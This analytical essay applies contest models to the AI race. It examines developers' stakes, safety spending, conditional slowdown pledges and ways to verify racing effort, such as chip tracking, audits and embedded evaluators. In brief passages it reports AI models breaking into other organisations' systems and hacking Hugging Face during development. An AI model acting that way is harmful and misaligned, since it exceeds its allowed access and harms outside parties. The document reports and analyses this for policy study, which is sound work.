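Under the rule, as in the theory, people with a higher stake spend more. But someone who follows the rule ignores the rival's stake, so they don't spend less when the rival cares very little or a great deal. In the standard contest model, a favourite with a very high stake discourages the underdog, which can happen only if the underdog takes the favourite's stake into account.

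Second players could see how much the first player had spent, yet many either dropped out or spent the same amount or slightly more, whatever their own stake. If the first player spends 50 and the second has a stake of 100, the second player's best reply is 21, for an expected gain of about 9, whereas matching the 50 gives an expected gain of zero. Slightly outspending a rival guarantees victory in an all-pay auction, but in this contest it gives only about an even chance. If developers respond to each other in the same way, they will act as if a small lead in effort matters more than it does, and a small increase in one developer's effort could make its rival either match it in full or drop out. A company has more time and expertise than a laboratory player to work out a better reply, but it has to estimate how much its rivals are spending and what winning is worth to them.

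## What is known about real developers' stakes and their spending on safety?

Outsiders have to infer a developer's stake from what the company sells, owes and gives up. The stake isn't reported in any set of accounts, partly because it depends on what the developer would have left if a rival won. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to describe its business in detail before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) runs to more than 300 pages, nearly a third of them about risks.

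### One product or many

Anthropic told investors that it gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Advertising made up about three-quarters of 2024 revenue at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and about 98 per cent at Meta, according to their annual reports. Both companies could fall behind in AI and still have large businesses.

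To illustrate with invented figures, suppose leading in AI is worth $1 trillion more than trailing, and a disaster would destroy everything. A specialist that would be worth $0.3 trillion if it trailed has a loss-to-stake ratio of 0.3. A conglomerate with other businesses worth $3 trillion has a ratio of 3, so it should be far more cautious.

But AI also threatens search and advertising. If a rival's win would cost the conglomerate $1 trillion of its other business, its stake doubles to $2 trillion, its disaster loss falls to $2 trillion, and the ratio of that loss to its stake drops to 1. It then has twice the specialist's stake but is still more cautious. Dependence on a single product is therefore better evidence of a low ratio than of a high stake.

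### Money already promised

Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing power, largely regardless of how much it uses. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives these figures from the prospectus. The total equals about eight years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, although that pace was 14 times the pace a year earlier. About 80 per cent of that revenue came from customers who pay by use, many of whom could switch quickly to a better model. Anthropic would still owe most of this money if it lost customers to a rival, which raises its stake.

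The contracts also make Anthropic's situation more like the one in the fixed-budget models. Once a company has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them, leaving them idle saves nothing, so it can only decide how to divide them between serving customers, speed and safety.

Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August 2026 to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as quarterly growth fell from 145 to 45 per cent. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak quarter partly to Anthropic models that users disliked and a strong model from OpenAI. Share prices move for many reasons, but a fall of this size suggests that falling behind for even a few months can sharply reduce a developer's valuation.

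### How much a lead is worth

More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. But none of the leading paid providers has stayed ahead for long, and models that anyone can download are only about four months behind. A lead is currently valuable but short, so AI development looks more like a series of contests than a single decisive one.

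Developers may expect this to change. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves itself, and that the company believes it will lose to rivals if it fails. A developer that expects such AI to turn a small lead into a permanent one has a much higher stake than one would estimate from its current sales.

Concern for safety can also raise a developer's stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Dario Amodei's reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic. Amodei argues that demonstrating responsible practices for building AI puts pressure on the whole industry, and that doing so is "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". A developer that believes this will want to lead for reasons other than profit.

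### Beliefs about disaster

Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimates a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI kills humans within a decade.

These figures estimate the probability of a disaster, not the disaster loss, which is how bad it would be for the developer. Two executives could both put the probability at 20 per cent and still disagree about whether the prize is worth the risk. Amodei's decision to keep building doesn't show that he has a low loss-to-stake ratio either, since he may think most of the danger would remain if Anthropic stopped.

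A company's own loss is also limited. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

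OpenAI became a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation in October 2025. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, its directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. This is stricter than a duty to balance the mission against other interests, but the directors still judge what the mission requires.

Such arrangements let a company accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for its shares as a result. But the arrangements don't oblige the company to slow down. A founder who is free of shareholders could instead spend more on winning, as the teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model do.

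### Governments and foreign rivals

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals panel upheld that label in September. By refusing, Anthropic gave up government business and political support, which is stronger evidence of its priorities than any statement. But the dispute was about how customers may use its models, so it shows little about how much speed the company would give up for safety.

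Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports that Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves both commercial advantage and America's lead. He also counts refusing to sell to companies based in China among Anthropic's costly choices. Distrust of a rival raises a developer's stake and lowers its disaster loss, so Anthropic may be willing to run more risk to beat a Chinese developer than to beat Google. A single figure for Anthropic's stake would not show that difference.

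### Slowing down if others do

Fudenberg and Koh quote a willingness to pause expressed at Davos in January 2026, and this became a common position over the year. In June, Anthropic supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, as Fortune (2026) reported. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' statement, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*.

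On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, all supported him, but industry leaders disagreed about how to achieve it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei wanted government regulation, while Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about the risks "a hoax".

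In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One proposed measure for these limits was how accurately a newly trained model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures on that measure but warning that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

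These statements are weaker evidence about stakes than they seem. As in Gan's model, even a developer with a high stake can gain from a common limit, because the limit doesn't change its chance of winning. OpenAI went further than any of these conditional offers in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI's stake against such a rival would be close to zero, but OpenAI would decide whether any rival qualified.

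### What developers have given up alone

Restraint that a developer's rivals don't share is stronger evidence of how much it values safety, because it lowers the developer's chance of winning. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after its models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the start-up Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that in late September OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests.

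In Gan's base case, a month's delay reduces a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent, so delays like these are real but modest sacrifices. Developers also have commercial reasons for them, because better security protects trade secrets as well as the public, and a model that hacks strangers exposes its maker to lawsuits.

Amodei lists costly choices that include strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the company's Mythos model, and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. The gift resembles a very small windfall clause. In Bova and colleagues' formula, if every developer gave away 5 per cent of the prize and valued donated money 70 per cent as much as money it kept, effective enmity between developers would fall by only about 4 per cent.

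But Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. An outside assessment found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The wish for a common slowdown had little visible effect on the company's own pace, though this doesn't make the essay insincere.

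### Promises rewritten because of rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop under certain conditions, whatever its rivals did. In the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said the reason was the danger of leaving the race to less careful rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made the same case to *Time*, according to the newsletter Memorandum. In October, Amodei gave a different reason for the change, saying that the company needed flexibility.

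OpenAI's policy also makes safety depend on competitors, because it allows the company to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them. The two policies support the contest models' basic premise that developers adjust their precautions to those of their rivals. They can't show which company has the higher stake, because any developer that cares who wins has some reason to write such a clause.

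### What Anthropic's 6 per cent measures

Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. But its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The best available figure comes from the company's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

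Anthropic measured how it divided the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6 per cent went to safety, and for research carried out by AI agents the share was about 12 per cent. Safety here includes alignment (making AI do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Work that helped safety and capability equally counted as capability, so the company calls the figures conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

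A stricter definition would give a lower figure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting a project as capability research if it makes AI more capable at all, even when it mainly improves safety. Much alignment research might then count as capability research, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. A company could assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still use only a small share of its computing power for it, because training a large model uses so much.

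The 6 per cent is lower than the roughly 9 per cent of research computing power that safety gets in Gan's illustrative full-speed case. Anthropic's definitions may explain the difference.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, 6 per cent of the research part of that bill was at most about $540 million, or 3 per cent of revenue. The true figure is lower because much of the bill was for serving customers. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

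The share can't be converted into a level of danger. In the fixed-budget illustration, a developer that put 6 per cent of its budget into safety would cause a disaster 94 per cent of the time if it won, far above even Amodei's estimate for AI as a whole. But the illustration assumes that safety rises in proportion to its share of the budget, and the first few per cent may achieve much more than the rest. The share is more useful for tracking changes in one company's priorities.

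### Fixed shares, published research and testing time

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would give 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, and people familiar with its work told *Fortune* that it had never received close to that amount. Because the pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023, it would have become a much smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

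Published research is indirect evidence of how companies use their staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of developers' public research and finds that it has fallen steadily at Anthropic. It traces Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly to 2023. It also offers an innocent explanation for the fall, which is that safety's share of all research may have stayed the same while the people who build products began to publish more. Companies also choose what to publish, and they have stronger reasons to keep capability research secret than safety research.

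There is even less evidence on testing time. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Automated tests may have replaced some of that work, so the shorter period doesn't prove that OpenAI tested less. Anthropic warned investors that AI which helps to build its successors could produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

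Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion on the revenue figures that The Indian Express and Mowshowitz report, several times the upper bound on half a year's spending on safety computing. Not all the violations were dangerous, but stricter enforcement could cost more than much of the safety research does.

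### Can developers be ranked by stake?

The evidence supports only a loose ranking. Anthropic, and probably OpenAI, depend far more on AI than Alphabet or Meta do. If only money matters, this suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have lower loss-to-stake ratios. But their legal form and their leaders' stated fear of disaster suggest higher ratios. The documents don't show which effect is stronger.

Heavy spending alone doesn't show how much a developer wants to win, because it also reflects ability and wealth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. That could mean that OpenAI badly wants to win, or that investors were unusually willing to fund it. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so its budget also strongly reflects investors' confidence.

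Even restraint can be hard to interpret. OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing in 2026. The Los Angeles Times connects the decision to mounting safety risks, while Yeni Şafak reports that the company wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first. The first explanation suggests that OpenAI would lose a lot in a disaster, while the second is an ordinary business reason to wait.

It is therefore still unknown whether developers with higher stakes spend a smaller share on safety. A test would need comparable figures from several companies, which Anthropic has asked others to publish. It would also have to account for how rich each company is, because in the fixed-budget illustration the richer of two developers put a smaller share into speed, although both had the same attitude to disaster. If Alphabet reported a higher safety share than Anthropic, the difference might be due to its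 greater wealth.

Changes within one company would be easier to interpret than differences between companies. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together. If its safety share rose soon after such an agreement, while its funding and leadership stayed the same, that would be fairly direct evidence that competition had been holding the share down.

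## Can the effort put into winning be verified?

Anthropic calculated that 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety, and readers have to take its word for the figure. A government that wanted to limit racing, or a rival that had agreed to slow down, would need stronger evidence.

Effort is observable if rivals can see it, and verifiable if somebody can prove it to an outsider, such as a court or a foreign government, well enough to base a rule, contract or treaty on it. An engineer who has worked at two AI companies may have a good idea of how hard each one is racing, but no court would fine a company based on that impression. Effort can also be verifiable without being observable, because an inspector bound to secrecy can tell a regulator what a company is doing without informing its rivals.

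### Which arrangements need proof

In the contest models, developers don't need to observe or verify each other's efforts to reach an equilibrium. They choose their efforts at the same time, so each needs only a correct belief about what its rivals will choose. With stakes of 100 and 25, the favourite puts in 16 units of effort because it expects the underdog to put in 4, which it can work out from the two stakes.

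Rules that change the race can be enforced only if breaches can be proved. Suppose two developers each have a stake of 100 and α is 1, so without a rule each spends 25 and expects to gain 25. A government then caps speed effort at 10. If both comply, each still wins half the time and expects to gain 40. But if one stays at 10, the other does best by spending 21.6, which raises its chance of winning to 68 per cent and its expected gain to about 46.8. To deter this, the government needs a fine of at least 6.8 if it can prove every breach. If it can prove only one breach in ten, the fine has to be about 68, or two-thirds of what the developer stands to win.

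Other arrangements need proof of different things:

| Arrangement | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|
| A race without rules | Nothing, if each developer predicts its rivals correctly |
| Restraint that lasts only while rivals hold back too | Rivals' behaviour, well enough to convince the other developers |
| A cap or tax on speed effort | Speed effort, well enough to convince a court |
| A treaty to slow down | Speed effort or progress, well enough to convince foreign governments |
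| Cheap computing power for safety research only | What the developer used it for |
| A tax on all computing power | Total computing power |
| A windfall clause | The winner's profits |

Total computing power and profits are the easiest of these to prove, but policies that rely on them are less precise. A tax on all computing power makes safety work more expensive as well as work on speed. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the government knows how productive each developer is and how much it fears disaster, and can charge each a different price for computing power. But the government still can't control how developers divide what they buy between safety and speed. Economists call this problem moral hazard, which arises when one side of a deal can't control what the other does afterwards.

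### Rank is easier to prove than effort

When effort is hard to measure, economists' standard argument for a contest is that an employer may find it cheaper to see which worker did best than to measure how much each one did. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen made this argument in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). James Malcomson added a legal argument in 1984. An employer that promises a bonus for hard work can save money by claiming that nobody worked hard, and a court can't tell whether that is true. An employer that promises to promote one worker out of ten has to promote somebody, and a court can check that it did.

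In an AI race, customers, investors and armed forces each award part of the prize by their own standards. There is no employer to promise the prize and no agreed finish line. Gan's race ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, but a company might consider the race won much earlier, when its AI can improve itself. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a definition of the new term within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

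In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. But this agreement between business partners didn't bind OpenAI's rivals to accept the panel's verdict.

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't prove that developers had slowed down. Under the Tullock formula, efforts of 20 and 10 give the same odds as efforts of 10 and 5, so the ranking would look the same if both developers halved their effort. This is acceptable to employers because they use tournaments to get more effort out of their workers. A government worried about an AI race wants developers to put less effort into speed, so it has to measure that effort or the progress that results.

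### The same chips do everything

Research, safety work and customer services all use the same chips, and Gan assumes that a developer's stock of chips grows at the same rate however it uses them. An inspector who counted only chips would therefore record the same numbers whether the three developers raced or followed a common rule, although the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if they race and 6 per cent if they follow the rule.

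Even an accurate count of Anthropic's chips could not have shown what share of the company's effort went to safety, because that depends on what each piece of work was for.

### More progress from the same chips

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

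In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. If better methods doubled the pace instead, a regulator would have to cut research computing by three-quarters to return to the old pace, and cut it again after the next improvement. A fixed cap on computing power therefore limits progress less as methods improve, even if every developer obeys it.

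### Work that serves safety and speed

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work also protects the trade secrets that help Anthropic stay ahead, so an accountant could record the hours staff spent on it but couldn't say what fraction was safety effort.

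The definition of safety research can decide whether a company complies with a rule. Suppose a developer puts 6 per cent of its research computing into work that helps only safety and another 10 per cent into work that helps both safety and capability. Its safety share is 6 per cent if mixed work counts as capability research, as in Anthropic's figures, and 16 per cent if it counts as safety. A law requiring 10 per cent would need to specify the definition, and inspectors would still have to judge which projects were mixed.

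### Models that outsiders haven't seen

A developer's released products can be a poor guide to its progress. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

These models changed METR's estimate. Anthropic's own document on a released model, Haiku 5.5, had put its pace at 1.7 times the earlier rate, and with the newer unreleased models METR's figure rose to 1.9. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that, apart from one jump, there was no acceleration at all. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

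Published safety documents can leave the same gap. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR studied only Anthropic, and without similar access to OpenAI and Google, it couldn't establish whether Anthropic was ahead of them.

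### Counting researchers when AI does research

A government could try to limit the number of people who work on capability research, but AI may change how much each person can do. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

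The difference between 12 times for individuals and about twice for the company still shows how poorly a headcount would measure effort. If a treaty limited each developer to 500 capability researchers, those researchers could do the work of 1,000 unaided people at a multiple of two and 6,000 at a multiple of 12, so a developer's effective effort could grow sixfold without any hiring.

As AI systems take over research from people, some effort may also become easier to measure, at least for an inspector with access to company records. AI research uses computing power, and Anthropic has published a separate safety share for its AI agents.

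### What chip counts can establish

Computing power is probably the easiest input to count. Advanced chips are physical goods that only a few companies make, and the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of electricity. Outsiders can already make rough estimates. Epoch AI, for example, puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10 to 15 per cent. An economist could use that range to compare developers, but it is probably too wide for a court, since its upper end is one and a half times its lower end.

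Other checks look at how developers use the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for very large training runs, in three steps:

- Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory, in a form that an inspector can check later.
- The developer keeps records of how it trained the model. The inspector repeats parts of the training to confirm that they lead to the snapshots.
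- Governments keep track of advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which chips to check.

Such a system could support a rule against training runs above a certain size, because it would show what a developer trained and how much computing power the training used. It would be less useful for a rule about speed in general, because developers find many better algorithms in smaller experiments, and a training record doesn't show whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable. The proposal also depends on chip makers cooperating and on changes to the software that runs the chips.

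Some proposals have a narrower purpose. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports a chip security bill. The version senators introduced in 2025 would require exporters of advanced chips to build in a way to confirm where the chips are. That could help enforce export controls on China, but it wouldn't show whether a chip's owner uses it for speed, safety or serving customers.

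### How precise would a limit on research have to be?

If inspectors could look inside a company, they could check how it divided its computing power and directly limit the share used for capability research. A stricter limit would require more precise measurement, because a given increase in that share would add more risk. In Gan's model, raising a common limit from 0.06 to 5 per cent of computing power increases the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 40 per cent, while raising it from 10 to 50 per cent increases the chance only from 52 to 75 per cent.

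An error of five percentage points would therefore matter little under a lenient limit but could undo most of the benefit of a strict one. Disputes over mixed work could easily account for five points on their own. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but similar problems would arise whenever the first small amounts of capability research add most of the danger.

### Limiting progress or setting dates

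A regulator could measure how quickly models improve instead of measuring inputs. This would automatically account for better algorithms and AI researchers, but measurements of progress are still imprecise. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If a law had limited the company to 1.5 times its earlier pace, the best estimate would have shown a clear breach, but Anthropic could have argued that it had complied because the range extended below 1.5.

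The index behind the estimate also covers tasks whose results are easy to check. METR warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, might have been unusually slow. OpenAI's proposal to base limits on how well a model predicts text would avoid some disputes over which tasks to include, but a regulator would still have to decide how much improvement in prediction would be dangerous.

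Dates are easier to prove than the purpose of every experiment. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times reports that he recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. To check such a wait, an inspector inside the company would have to establish when a model was ready and when researchers began using it. Someone would still have to define what counts as improving a later model.

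A 90-day wait could have a substantial effect, because METR's dates suggest that Anthropic's three recent internal models finished training only a month or two apart. At that pace, the company could finish a new model before the wait for the previous one was over. A 14-day wait would take up much less of the gap between models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the overall pace.

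### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals with safety practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
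- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Gan adds that the companies don't have to publish the results. An auditor might therefore learn a lot about how fast a company's models were improving without having to tell the company's rivals or the public.

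In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. If audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the old pace would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the developers would then raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, which would bring the chance back up to 66 per cent. Even if the four layers became law, each company would still be free to choose its speed.

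This result follows almost directly from Gan modelling the accord as a change in safety with no limit on research. In reality, an audit could delay a company if it found a serious problem and the board committee insisted on fixing it before training continued. Gan accepts that the model can't show how well the monitoring works. The result is most convincing for a company that passes its audits, since nothing in the accord then gives it a reason to slow down.

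An agreement on speed would also raise a question under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings might cause concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

### Evaluators inside the companies

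Amodei's essay also describes embedded evaluators as the key step towards being able to verify promises to slow down. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six METR employees. They have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

The evaluators can't see customer data or confidential legal advice, and by default they don't see the design of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share design details when there is a strong enough reason. The six also keep their work separate from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

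METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

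In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Delays matter more for findings about speed than for most others. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a report published three months late would miss about as much progress as Anthropic used to make in six months.

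Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there by invitation and can't order Anthropic to change anything. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports researchers' concerns that AI companies can influence independent reviews by controlling access to information. Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but argues that neither has provided fully employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

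The evaluators' main task is to check safety practice, not to measure effort put into speed. They could still verify a precise promise about speed, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

METR's study of Anthropic's pace, which was separate from the embedded team's work, shows how hard it is to make such evidence public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give others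 "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it may well be right, because the best evidence of why a developer is speeding up is also likely to help its rivals.

An agreement to slow down may not need that evidence to be public. Each developer needs to know only whether the others kept to the limit, and an evaluator they all trusted could tell them without revealing any company's methods. The same evaluator, or several using the same standards, would need access to every company in the agreement. China's government would be unlikely to accept assurances from an American nonprofit invited by American companies, and the US government would want equally strong proof from Chinese developers.

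## What happens to the race when effort is hidden?

Without an evaluator they all trust, developers have to guess how capable their rivals are, whether those rivals have slowed down and how much they want to win. The models differ on whether this guesswork makes the race more dangerous.

### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, where µ is again the maximum capability:

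| Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Teams that know nothing are the safest in every row, because they can't tell when a slight cut in safety would change the winner.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, and the chance that both are weak falls with the square of µ.

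When every capability is public, the danger comes from close rivals, because a leader with a small lead has to cut safety to stay ahead. Doubling µ only roughly halves the chance of a small lead, which is why the results for public knowledge are so poor in the bottom row.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. The top row shows this exception to the rule that more information means more danger.

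*Racing to the Precipice* suggested in 2013 that AI teams were close to knowing nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that can measure how fast their own models improve now know a good deal more, so the relevant comparison today is between each team knowing only its own capability and every team knowing everyone's.

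### What a gradual contest changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this model but dropped the rule that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete under the logit form, applied to the gap between their scores, and a parameter m measures decisiveness. As m goes to infinity, the formula becomes Armstrong and colleagues' rule, so the sharp cut-off explains why the two papers disagree.

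In the main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6. At that point, a state that is level with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 per cent by lowering its safety by a tenth of the scale.

In the model, close rivals choose more safety when the contest is more gradual. Two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(m · e), or full safety if that exceeds 1, where e is enmity and a higher m makes the contest less gradual. At an enmity of 0.9, they choose full safety when m is 2, 0.44 when m is 5, 0.11 when m is 20, and none when the highest score always wins.

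As m falls and the contest becomes less decisive, outcomes improve more slowly when capabilities are secret than when they are public. With secret capabilities, the winner usually has a comfortable lead in performance, so a slightly lower m barely changes anyone's chances or choices. Rivals who know each other's capabilities end up almost level, so every change in m affects their chances.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness suits the early stages of research, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. In one of their historical examples, the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and launched its own first satellite within four months. In another, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since each could have other explanations.

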